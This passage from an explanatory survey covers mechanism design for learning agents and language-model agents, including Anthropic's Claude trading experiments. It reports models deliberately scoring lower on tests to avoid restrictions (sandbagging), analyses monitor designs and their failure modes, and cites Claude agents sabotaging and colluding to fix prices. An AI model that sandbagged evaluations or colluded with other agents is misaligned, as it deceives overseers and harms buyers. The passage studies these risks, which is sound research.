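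The buyer in the auction needs a related form of protection, because its mistake was to ignore what it had learned when its value was different. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm that, at each value, has low regret compared with behaving as it would at any lower value. This is close to incentive compatibility, so the buyer's average purchases and payments satisfy the same constraints as in a truthful auction, and the seller can't earn significantly more than it would by charging the best fixed price.

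### Designing for agents that almost best-respond

Regret bounds also help designers who don't want to exploit the agent. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2025) reduces repeated play against a no-regret agent to a one-shot problem in which the agent approximately best-responds. The designer knows the agent's payoffs and how likely each state of the world is, and controls only its own strategy.

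Suppose the designer repeats one strategy and the agent's average regret is $r$. If the intended response is better for the agent than any other by a margin $\delta$, the agent can choose something else in at most a fraction $r/\delta$ of rounds. Creating the margin lowers the designer's payoff by an amount proportional to $\delta$, so its loss per round is on the order of $\delta+r/\delta$, which is smallest when $\delta=\sqrt r$. If the agent's total regret over $T$ rounds is $\sqrt T$, then after a million rounds $r=0.001$ and the designer's loss is on the order of 0.03 per round. If the agent also has low swap regret, the designer can't earn much more than the one-shot optimum.

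*Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) removes the assumption that everyone knows how likely each state is. In its example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator then decides whether to approve it. The company wants every drug approved, while the regulator wants to approve only the good ones. If both know that a third of drugs are good, the company's best trial recommends approval for every good drug and half of the bad ones. Half of the recommended drugs are then good, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them. Two thirds of all drugs therefore reach the market, compared with one third under a perfectly accurate trial.

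If the company doesn't know what share of drugs are good, it can forecast that share from the quality of past drugs. It then picks the trial that would do best in the worst case, assuming only that the regulator's response is within $\epsilon$ of optimal. The trial above would be a poor choice because it leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting the recommended drugs, so a slight error could lead the regulator to reject everything. If the trial instead recommends 45% of bad drugs, about 53% of the recommended drugs are good, and the regulator has a clear reason to approve them. About 63% of all drugs are then approved.

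The company knows both sides' payoffs, eventually learns each drug's quality, and controls the trials. Over time it does nearly as well as if it had always used the best single trial, taking into account how the regulator would have responded to that trial. This holds for any sequence of drugs, but the regulator must do more than keep its ordinary regret low. A regulator with private information could keep its regret low while using that information only under some trials, so an early mistake by the company might permanently change the regulator's behaviour.

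Camara and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent has low *counterfactual internal regret*, which requires it to make full use of any information that its behaviour under other policies would reveal. The company's regret then vanishes if it knows what the regulator knows, or if the regulator has no private information. If the regulator may know more, some regret remains, because the company has to choose a trial that works for every kind of private information the regulator might have.

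The company also commits to ignoring the regulator's past decisions when it designs new trials. Otherwise the regulator might reject good drugs now to get more informative trials later. That could be sensible, but it would give the regulator high regret, and the company's guarantee would no longer apply.

### Paying learners to reach an equilibrium

Learners may settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) study a mediator who can pay the players but not charge them. The mediator knows the players' payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and a bound on their regret, but not which algorithms they use.

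Suppose the target is an equilibrium in which each player takes one definite action. The mediator promises player $i$

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if everyone plays the target,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if } i \text{ plays the target but someone else does not,}\\ 0 & \text{if } i \text{ does not play the target.}\end{cases}$$

In a stag hunt, let each player get 1 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 0.75 for hunting hare. With $\alpha=0.05$, the mediator's payments raise the total for hunting stag to 1.05 whatever the other player does, so both agents learn to hunt stag. The mediator must pay 1.05 to a player who hunts stag alone, but once both hunt stag, it pays each of them only 0.05 per round.

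In any game, this rule makes the target action better than every alternative by at least $\alpha$, so a player whose average regret is $r$ can depart from it in at most about a fraction $r/\alpha$ of the rounds. With $n$ players, the average payment to each is at most on the order of $\alpha+nr/\alpha$, and the mediator minimises this bound by setting $\alpha=\sqrt{nr}$. If total regret grows as $\sqrt T$, the average payment falls as $T^{-1/4}$ and total payments grow as $T^{3/4}$. For example, playing sixteen times as many rounds halves the average payment and multiplies the total by eight.

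No fixed total budget, however large, is enough to steer learners in every game. Zhang and colleagues describe learners that play a bad equilibrium whenever it remains an equilibrium under the mediator's offers. When it doesn't, they play actions for which the mediator must pay more than 1/2. A budget of $B$ can cover at most $2B$ such rounds, so the learners play the bad equilibrium in all other rounds. Their total regret still stays within a bound of order $\sqrt T$.

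Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make. In one version of the stag hunt, any payment that encourages stag also goes to players in the good equilibrium, unless the mediator makes it at points that play rarely reaches. Payments there have to be large to affect anyone's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on each round's payments works for all such games. If the limit can grow slowly with $T$, steering is possible, and average payments fall as $T^{-1/8}$.

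Payments alone can't always steer players to an equilibrium in which they randomise. A mediator who can also give advice can steer them to any equilibrium in a broad class called Bayes-correlated equilibria, because following the advice becomes the target action and the same approach then works.

If the target isn't an equilibrium, the mediator may have to keep paying the players forever. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) proves this for some targets in a two-player investment game, even when the mediator also controls what the players learn about the state of the world. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player gains 0.2 by defecting against a cooperator, for example, the mediator has to pay each player at least 0.2 per round to keep both cooperating, because the gain from defecting never goes away.

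### When the mediator doesn't know the payoffs

Zhang and colleagues also showed how to compute the best equilibrium while steering players towards it, but left open whether this is possible in games with several moves when the mediator sees only the moves made. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, give a method for that case, under an added assumption about how the players learn. Their mediator knows the structure of the game, its own objective and bounds on the players' regret, but not the players' payoffs.

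The mediator first measures payoffs by offering payments. Suppose an agent's best action earns it 0.3 more than some action $a$. If the mediator pays more than 0.3 for $a$, the agent learns to play it, and if the mediator pays less, the agent learns to play something else. The mediator could estimate this gap by trying one payment at a time, but a payment close to 0.3 would leave the agent almost indifferent. Any behaviour would then be consistent with low regret, so the mediator would learn little from the test.

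The mediator tests two payments at each step. If it knows only that the gap is between 0 and 1, it tries 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the result at 0.25 is unclear, but at 0.75 the agent plays $a$ in at least three quarters of the rounds. The gap is then at most about 0.83, after allowing for the agent's regret. At least one of the two tests always gives a clear result, and each pair shrinks the range by at least a sixth. In a one-shot game with several players, the mediator tests one player at a time and pays the others 2 per round to keep their actions nearly fixed.

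The mediator then uses the estimates to compute the correlated equilibrium that best serves its objective, and steers the players toward it with advice and payments. With high probability, both the players' departures from the advice and the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Average payments shrink as $T^{-1/8}$.

The mediator gives each test a new label, called a context, and the strong added assumption is that each agent starts learning afresh whenever it sees a new label. An agent that carries over what it learned in earlier tests could produce misleading measurements. The method also measures only the payoffs that agents act on, which may be false if their principals misreport, as in the auctions discussed earlier.

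Another obstacle is the number of tests required. In a one-shot game with $n$ players and $M$ joint actions, learning payoffs to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $Mn^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds. If 15 drivers each choose between two lanes once, $M$ is 32,768, and learning payoffs to within 0.1 takes on the order of ten billion rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar ran their experiments on a stag hunt and on Kuhn poker, a very small card game.

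### Finding the smallest effective transfers

With only one agent to influence, a principal can use a similar method in a Markov decision process. In Helou (2026), *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, the agent's actions affect its own reward, the principal's reward and the next state. The principal doesn't know the agent's preferences, but in each state it can offer a payment, or *transfer*, for each action. Let $Q_a(s,a)$ be the most the agent can earn in total if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The smallest transfer that makes the agent willing to take $a$ is

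$$\tau^\star_s(a)=\max_{a'}Q_a(s,a')-Q_a(s,a).$$

In the first phase, the principal estimates these transfers by holding each offer fixed for a batch of episodes and recording how often the agent accepts it. In the second phase, it treats the estimates as the prices of the agent's actions and uses reinforcement learning to find which actions are worth paying for.

Suppose an agent can take a fast route worth 10 to it or a cleaner detour worth 7, and the detour saves the principal 5 in pollution. The principal pays the agent 3 to take the detour and gains 2. If the detour saved the principal only 2, it wouldn't pay, and the fast route would be better overall. The payment only brings the agent back to the 10 it could have earned anyway, so any increase in total welfare goes to the principal. The principal therefore earns most by maximising total welfare.

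Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible welfare goes to zero, assuming the agent has low regret under any sequence of transfers and visits every state often enough during each batch. If the agent's total regret over $T$ episodes grows as $\sqrt T$, batches of about $T^{0.8}$ episodes satisfy the theorem's conditions and let the principal estimate transfers to within almost $T^{-0.4}$. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the total welfare loss is then about 63,000 over a million episodes, or 0.06 per episode, provided the principal's own learning algorithm does at least this well.

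If a transfer is even slightly too low, the agent would prefer another action, so in practice the principal should add a small margin to its estimates. Helou's simulation gives a Q-learning agent a fixed subsidy for a detour that reduces pollution. The subsidy raises welfare, which shows that transfers can help, but the simulation doesn't test whether a principal can find the right transfers with the two-phase scheme.

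| Source | What the designer knows | What it controls | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Chen | Agent's payoffs and the probability of each state | Its own strategy | Close to the one-shot optimum |
| Camara and colleagues | Both sides' payoffs and past states | A policy each round | Close to the best fixed policy, if the agent has no information the designer lacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Players' payoffs and a regret bound | Payments and advice | Players reach the chosen equilibrium and average payments vanish |
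| Yorulmaz and Başar | The game's structure, its own objective and regret bounds | Payments, advice and contexts | Players approach the designer's best correlated equilibrium and average payments vanish |
| Helou | States and actions, but not the agent's preferences | A transfer for each action in each state | Average welfare approaches the maximum |

### Choosing a learning rule

An agent's designer must decide how much protection against exploitation is worth providing. The simplest rule, which always plays the action with the highest total past payoff, offers very little. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that any deterministic rule can do badly against an opponent who predicts its choices. If payoffs are 0 or 1, the opponent can make the chosen action earn 0 and every other action earn 1 in each round. The agent then earns nothing, while some fixed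 action would have earned at least 1/2 per round. Multiplicative weights avoids this by randomising, but it is mean-based, so it is still vulnerable to the schemes described above.

A builder can turn an ordinary no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one with a method by Blum and Mansour, which Hartline explains. An agent with $k$ actions runs $k$ copies of the algorithm, one for each action. In each round, copy $\ell$ proposes playing action $a$ with probability $q_{\ell a}$. The agent then finds probabilities $x_1,\dots,x_k$ that satisfy

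$$x_a=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}x_\ell\,q_{\ell a}\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

and plays each action $a$ with probability $x_a$. This makes the chance of consulting copy $a$ equal to the chance of playing action $a$. Each copy can therefore take responsibility for the rounds in which the agent plays its action. Because the copy has low regret, no single replacement for that action would have done much better.

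The agent has to run $k$ algorithms and solve these equations every round, and it also learns more slowly. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives bounds on average regret after $T$ rounds of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}\;\text{ for ordinary regret}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{T}}\;\text{ for swap regret.}$$

With 100 possible bids and a million auctions, the bounds are about 0.004 for ordinary regret and 0.043 for swap regret. By these bounds, the agent needs 100 times as many auctions to bring its swap regret down to the same level as its ordinary regret. The slower learning is easiest to justify for an agent that faces a long series of prices set by one seller. An agent with two actions, or one playing a constant-sum game, doesn't need the extra protection.

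A no-swap-regret learner limits the optimiser to its Stackelberg value but may let it reach that value much sooner than a mean-based learner would. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which an optimiser who doesn't know its best commitment can find it in a polynomial number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many against mean-based learners.

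Limiting the optimiser does not always benefit the learner. In the three-action game, the exploited learner earns a total of 0. If the optimiser committed to playing Top and Bottom equally often, the learner would also earn 0 by best responding. Braverman and colleagues leave open whether a buyer could sometimes do better with an exploitable algorithm than with a protected one.

A builder who chooses a no-swap-regret algorithm keeps the benefits of steering, because Zhang and colleagues' payments require only low ordinary regret, which low swap regret implies. But steering may cost more if the mediator has to rely on the weaker regret bound. The average payment needed grows with the square root of average regret, so the weaker bound would double the payment for an agent with 16 actions.

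## Language-model agents whose aims and abilities are unknown

The designers in the previous section knew the agent's payoffs, or at least that it learned with low regret, but the designer of a market for language models may know neither. A model's aims and abilities emerge from its training, and nobody specifies them in advance. When a language-model agent gets a bad result, it may not have known what its principal wanted, may have known but played badly, or may have been pursuing something else. These causes require different remedies but can produce results that look the same.

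### A type that includes abilities

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) widen the definition of an agent's type to cover this uncertainty. The type consists of the agent's preferences, the actions it can carry out, its beliefs about the state of the world, and how accurate a signal of that state it will get before acting. If a model's choices are consistent enough, it behaves as if it were maximising some payoff, which may depend on the prompt, so the preferences needn't describe anything inside the model.

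The agent first reports a type. The mechanism then sets a reward for each action, using minus infinity for prohibited actions, and recommends a plan that names an action for each signal the agent might receive. The agent then sees its signal and acts, and it may ignore the plan.

Let $C(t)$ be the set of types that an agent of type $t$ can pass for, including its own. If the mechanism doesn't randomise, honesty and obedience are optimal when

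$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(a_t(s),\theta)+r(t,a_t(s),\theta)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_t(d(s),\theta)+r(\hat t,d(s),\theta)\big]$$

for every report $\hat t$ in $C(t)$, true or false, and every rule $d$ that picks actions the agent can really take. Here $s$ is the signal, $\theta$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the recommended plan, $u_t$ is the agent's own payoff and $r$ is the reward. This is the double deviation again. An agent might pretend to be weak, receive loose permissions, and then do something that a weak agent couldn't have done.

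The set $C(t)$ distinguishes this model from the earlier ones, in which a participant could claim to be any type. A "report" can be a score on a test before deployment, an answer in an interview, or behaviour during a trial period. A model can claim harmless aims whatever its real aims are. It can also hide an ability by failing a coding test on purpose, but it can't fake one by passing a test that is beyond it. The revelation principle still holds, because an agent that can imitate another type can also send any message that type could have sent.

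Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models deliberately scored lower after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that the same pattern could arise without any planning by the model, because developers who retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving leave in place the misbehaviour they miss.

### Agents that underperform in evaluations

Bergemann and colleagues study this underperformance, often called *sandbagging*, in a deliberately simple model. The state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The designer wants the agent's action to equal the state, and she loses the square of the gap between them. The agent sees the state but prefers an action that exceeds it by the agent's *bias*, $b$. The agent's ability, $c$, is the highest action it can take. The designer can't see the state and can only cap the action, as with a spending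 limit. She can base the cap on the agent's test score.

If she knew the bias $b$, her best cap would be $1-b$. The agent hits a cap whenever the state is above it or less than $b$ below it. Raising the cap slightly helps her when the state is above the cap and hurts her when the state is less than $b$ below it, and the two effects balance when the cap is $1-b$. A cap above the agent's ability $c$ has no effect, so the effective cap is the smaller of $c$ and $1-b$.

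Suppose there are two kinds of agent, with abilities of 0.8 and 1.

| | Bias of weaker agent | Bias of abler agent | Best cap for weaker agent | Best cap for abler agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent is less biased | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Abler agent is more biased | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the more capable agent is less biased, it has no reason to fail the test on purpose, because failing would lower its cap from 0.9 to 0.6. The weaker agent would benefit from the higher cap but can't pass the test. The designer therefore does as well as if she knew each agent's ability and bias.

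When the more capable agent is also more biased, it can deliberately fail the test to raise its cap from 0.6 to 0.8. To prevent this, the designer must never set a lower cap for a higher score. If both kinds of agent are equally likely, the test then doesn't help her, because her best choice is a single cap of about 0.71 whatever the score. Her expected loss rises from 0.042 to 0.047.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that both results hold for a whole range of abilities. Testing achieves everything that full knowledge would if bias falls as ability rises, but it does no better than one cap for everyone if bias rises with ability. Testing can still help somewhat if agents of middling ability are the most biased, because the designer can treat the middle group alike and loosen the cap for agents that prove to be very able. AI developers' safety policies usually require more safeguards for more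 capable models. This is sensible if capable models are more dangerous, but it also gives a model whose aims are better served by fewer restrictions an incentive to score badly.

The negative result depends on the designer having only permissions to offer. If there are finitely many ability levels, the paper's general theorem implies that she could also reward a high score with a bonus large enough to make up for the tighter cap. Weaker agents couldn't claim the bonus because they can't pass the test. To offer the bonus, she would need to have something the agent values.

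The positive result depends on ability revealing bias. If all agents are equally able and differ only in bias, any of them can pass for any other. Bergemann and colleagues show that, as long as the biases aren't too large, no menu of permissions then beats a single cap of

$$1-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[b^2]}.$$

If biases of 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely, this is again 0.71. Asking such agents about their aims achieves nothing if permissions are the only reward for answering, so the designer needs other evidence.

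### A weaker model as monitor

A second model, the monitor, might supply that evidence, for instance by reading the agent's written reasoning. If the monitor knows the agent's bias $b$, it can cancel the bias by giving the agent a reward of $-2ba$ for action $a$, which makes the agent's best action equal to the state. But the monitor may have its own bias, $w$, and will then choose a reward that makes the agent's action too high by $w$.

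Suppose $w=0.1$. If the agent's bias is 0.3, a monitor that can only approve or reject the agent will approve it, and the human loses 0.09. A monitor that sets the rewards reduces this loss to 0.01. If the agent has no bias, the human loses nothing when the monitor approves it, but still loses 0.01 when the monitor sets the rewards.

Bergemann and colleagues remove this loss by restricting the monitor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. Every schedule permits two extreme actions, which attract the agent only if the monitor has misstated the agent's bias. The monitor would dislike these actions more than the human's preferred outcome, so it states the bias correctly. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's own bias.

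The scheme assumes that the monitor reads the bias perfectly. If the monitor underestimates the bias by 0.05 by mistake, the agent takes an extreme action in the top 5% of states. Without the extreme actions, the same mistake would move the agent's action by only 0.05.

### Scoring agents against each other's reports

When no monitor can check an agent's report, the designer may be able to compare it with other agents' reports. One of Bergemann and colleagues' examples can be adapted to two agents inspecting a software update. The update is equally likely to be safe or faulty. If it is safe, neither agent finds a bug. If it is faulty, exactly one does, and each is equally likely to find it. The human wants both agents to approve safe updates and reject faulty ones, but each agent always prefers to approve.

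An agent that finds nothing should believe there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. An agent that finds the bug knows that the other found nothing. The mechanism therefore treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report, and scores it by

$$\Lambda\Big[2\beta(\hat t_j)-\sum_k\beta(k)^2\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the forecast implied by the agent's own report, $\hat t_j$ is what the other agent reported, the sum runs over everything it could have reported, and $\Lambda$ sets the size of the reward. With $\Lambda=1$, the scores are as follows.

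| Own report | Other agent reports nothing | Other agent reports a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bug | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing expects a reward of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a bug. An agent that found the bug gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The mechanism then prohibits every action except the one the human wants, and subtracts from the reward any enjoyment the agent would have gotten from that action. An agent that likes approving updates therefore gains nothing from getting a faulty one approved.

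Bergemann and colleagues prove that these rewards can support any plan the agents can carry out, provided that agents of different types hold different beliefs about the others. The proof assumes that rewards are free and unlimited. If an agent could otherwise gain up to $M$ by lying, $\Lambda$ must be at least $M/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the squared distance between the two types' beliefs. In the software example, $\delta$ is 2/9, so a possible gain of 10 requires $\Lambda$ to be at least 45. If the two beliefs differed by only one percentage point, $\Lambda$ would have to be at least 50,000 for the same gain.

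An employer couldn't afford such payments to people. A developer can make a training reward as large as she likes, because it is only a number. But the theorem also requires that the agent value the reward as much as the theory assumes. A trained agent may pursue something other than the reward it was trained on, which is part of the problem the mechanism is supposed to solve.

The designer must also know what each type of agent believes about the others. The theorem shows only that honesty is one equilibrium. The software example has another, in which one agent always reports a bug and the other never does. Each gets the best score available given what the other does. The reports then contain no information, both agents reject every update, and the human gets the right outcome only half the time. The agent that always reports a bug scores 1, compared with an average of 2/3 under honesty.

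Some evidence suggests that this kind of scoring works on language models. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, who used an expert model to estimate how likely one model's answer was, given another's. They then trained a model to prefer answers that scored well. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost when it was trained to deceive.

### Markets run by Claude agents

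Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run two markets in which Claude agents traded on behalf of its staff. In *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised and haggled in a chat channel without consulting the employees again.

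The company ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents in one of the all-Opus markets made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants carried out these deals with real goods.

Since each participant's interview was the same in every copy, differences between the models' results mostly reflect how well they traded. In the mixed markets, participants made about two more deals when Opus represented them. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Much of this advantage is a transfer between participants,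 because the buyer pays any extra money the seller receives.

Participants didn't seem to notice the difference between the models' deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so the survey is too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

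The principals' instructions mattered less than which model the agent used. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on prices or on the chance of a sale. With 69 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect.

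Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, measured how accurately the agents represented participants' book preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude about their reading for roughly five minutes. Their agents then traded the books in an open market. Participants also ranked ten books so that the company could compare each person's ranking with the one their agent produced.

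The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it concluded that most of the market's shortfall came from missing information rather than poor trading. It then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

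The two projects' results are consistent. A better model gets its principal a better price, but it can't find the right book for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. In Project Deal, one agent had worked out its principal's taste but didn't know what he owned, so it bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Both markets were friendly, with small stakes, volunteers from one company and agents from one developer, so they provide little evidence about agents with aims of their own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports worse behaviour in experiments on groups of Claude agents, including sabotage, failures to coordinate, and collusion, which the next section covers. The agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool that takes a clear request and returns a clear response. They have more trouble when nobody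 is in charge and the other agents are long-lived peers with their own goals, as participants in a mechanism usually are.

### Which failures a mechanism can fix

Stronger incentives won't help an agent that doesn't know what its principal wants, because they don't give it better information. The designer can instead choose rules that require the agent to know less, or give it more chances to ask. Project Deal's agents couldn't check with their principals before closing a deal, and a single question would have prevented one of them from buying its principal a second snowboard. The designer can also choose rules under which principals have no reason to mislead their own agents, since a longer interview is of little use if the principal gains by giving false answers.

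If the agent plays badly, simpler rules can help. Haggling rewards skill, so a participant with a weaker model pays more. In a second-price auction, an agent only has to bid the value its principal reported, and a more capable rival has no better strategy. The designer can't always make the task this easy, though. GPT-4o usually picked the wrong bid even from Dube's menu of four, and larger rewards would not have taught it the right answer during the auction.

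Incentives are most useful when an agent's goals differ from the designer's. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply the economists' distinction between hidden information and hidden action to teams of language models. A model that supervises others doesn't see everything they have read, can't interpret their parameters, and often can't see their reasoning. This matters little if they share its goals. For cases where they don't, Rauba and colleagues recommend better screening to uncover hidden aims, and monitoring or outcome-based rewards to control hidden actions. The designer has to check the two remedies together, because an agent can misreport its information and also change its actions (a double deviation).

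What rewards can achieve also depends on what the designer can measure. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, rewards are useless if she can observe neither the agent's action nor the state of the world, but she can get the outcome she wants if she observes both exactly. Most real tasks fall in between. The model treats a long series of actions as a single choice, so it doesn't cover a designer who changes the rules as she watches the agent work.

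A designer can find out which failure she is dealing with by changing one thing at a time. She can give the agent its principal's full ranking, replace the model while keeping the information the same, or change what the agent stands to gain. Project Swap measured the agents' information and Project Deal varied the model, but neither gave an agent a reason to work against its principal. The effect of incentives is the hardest to test, because an agent that underperforms on purpose looks like one that plays badly. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks an ability, although a high score does prove that it has one.

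## When coordination by recommendation is safe

When every agent has good reason to be honest and follow the mechanism's advice, the mechanism works as its designer intended, but it may still leave some people worse off, such as participants who joined only because staying out had become a bad option, or customers who never dealt with the mechanism. The incentive conditions also assume that only one agent deviates and that there is only one recommender. These assumptions are doubtful when many agents run on the same few models.

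### Threats against agents that stay out

Guresti and colleagues train policies that hurt an absentee as much as possible. The Chicken game shows how this affects voluntary participation. Suppose everyone knows that both players are cautious. As before, each player gets 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1.

Without a mechanism, each player might toss a coin between daring and yielding, which is an equilibrium and gives each of them 1.5 on average. If a mechanism instead advises the first player to dare and the second to yield, total reward rises from 3 to 4, and neither player gains by disobeying. If the second player stays out of the mechanism, the first dares anyway, so the second still gets only 1. Because she gains nothing by staying out, the mechanism satisfies individual rationality, but it leaves her 0.5 worse off than the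 coin-toss equilibrium would.

A stronger test of voluntary participation is whether each participant does at least as well as she would without the mechanism. Tossing a coin to decide who dares would pass, because it gives each player 2 on average, but ReMBo's deterministic policies rule this out. The test also depends on what would happen without the mechanism, because this game has two other equilibria, in which the second player gets 1 or 3.

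The first player's threat is credible because he earns 3 by carrying it out. Carrying out other threats lowers the punisher's payoff. In the example from the section on training, a cautious punisher gives up 1 per round by daring against a bold absentee who always dares.

Guresti and colleagues reply that policies in code are hard to change during play, but this is less convincing if the punisher keeps learning. Suppose it uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and starts by daring 99% of the time. The odds that it yields grow by about 10.5% per round. After ten rounds it still dares about 97% of the time, but after 46 it yields half the time, and after 100 it almost always yields. By then the absentee's payoff has risen from 1 to nearly 3 per round, so in a long game an absentee can wait for the punisher to yield. A language-model agent's policy may change without retraining,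 because its principal can change its instructions.

Freezing the code would restore the threat of punishment but make accidents more harmful. ReMBo's designer leaves before play begins, so an agent whose report was lost in a network fault could be punished for the whole game, which would also hurt the agents punishing it. Guresti and colleagues leave finding punishments that agents would want to carry out to future work. A designer could require the remaining agents' policies to be best responses to each other and to the absentee. This would rule out some of the harshest threats, so the mechanism might have to give up some recommendations that depend on them.

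### Gains at outsiders' expense

A mechanism that every participant is glad to join can still harm other people. ReMBo is designed to maximise the participants' total reward, and if the participants are competing sellers, the highest total is what a cartel would earn.

In the earlier Cournot example, two firms face a price of 1 minus total output, and each unit costs $1/2$ to make. Without advice, each firm produces $1/6$, but their joint profit is highest if each produces $1/8$. In a one-shot game, a firm would disobey advice to produce $1/8$, because it could earn more by producing $3/16$.

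Over many periods, the mechanism can instead recommend a policy in which each firm produces $1/8$ as long as both have always done so, and $1/6$ otherwise. A firm that obeys earns about 0.0313 per period. A firm that overproduces earns 0.0352 once and 0.0278 in each later period, so obeying is better if the discount factor is above $9/17$ (about 0.53).

This mechanism passes every test that considers only the participants. Both firms gain by joining, and the punishment is credible because it is what they would do without the mechanism. But buyers now pay $3/4$ instead of $2/3$ and lose about 0.024 per period, 3.5 times what the firms gain. Strong incentives to obey hurt buyers more, because a cartel whose members wanted to cheat would soon break up.

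This problem has reached court in a case about rent-pricing software. RealPage's software recommends daily prices to American landlords, who don't have to follow them (Fortune, 2025). The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords, and that some of its features limited price cuts and aligned competitors' prices. Renters, who take no part in the mechanism, would pay for any such coordination.

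The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) resolved the federal claims against RealPage without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing. Its terms, as the Justice Department summarises them, require RealPage to stop using competitors' confidential data when it calculates rents. The company can train its models on such data only once the data is at least 12 months old, and the models can't estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts or aligned prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A July filing by the Justice Department (2026) refers to the judgment as entered.

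Renters brought their own case in Tennessee, and in October 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million (Law360, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*). The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

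Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a ruling that four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and injunctions but can't bring claims on behalf of their residents. In the federal government's case, a group of states argues that the RealPage settlement doesn't end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). The settlements restrict how RealPage makes recommendations, but they don't establish whether its earlier recommendations were illegal.

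Limiting the software's data should reduce its power to coordinate landlords. In Dai and Merotto's model of competing firms, a mediator can influence prices only through what the firms tell it. But a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage* called the federal settlement a "green light" for algorithmic price-fixing. Some evidence also suggests that sellers' agents can collude without confidential data. Anthropic placed between three and eight Claude agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic considers this collusion, though identical prices alone don't show how much buyers overpaid.

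A designer can avoid recommending a cartel by including outsiders in her objective. In the Cournot example, firms and buyers together gain about 0.111 per period if each firm produces $1/6$ and 0.094 if each produces $1/8$, so a designer who counted the buyers would not advise the firms to cut output. However, a company that sells its recommendations to the firms has little reason to choose this objective.

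### Agents that deviate together

The incentive conditions require that no agent can gain by disobeying while all the others obey. Suppose three agents share 3 units of bandwidth, and each can name one other agent as a partner or name nobody. If two agents name each other, they get 1.5 units each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each gets 1. A mechanism that recommends naming nobody satisfies the conditions, because an agent that names a partner alone gains nothing. But any two agents can gain 0.5 units each by naming each other, which makes the third lose 1.

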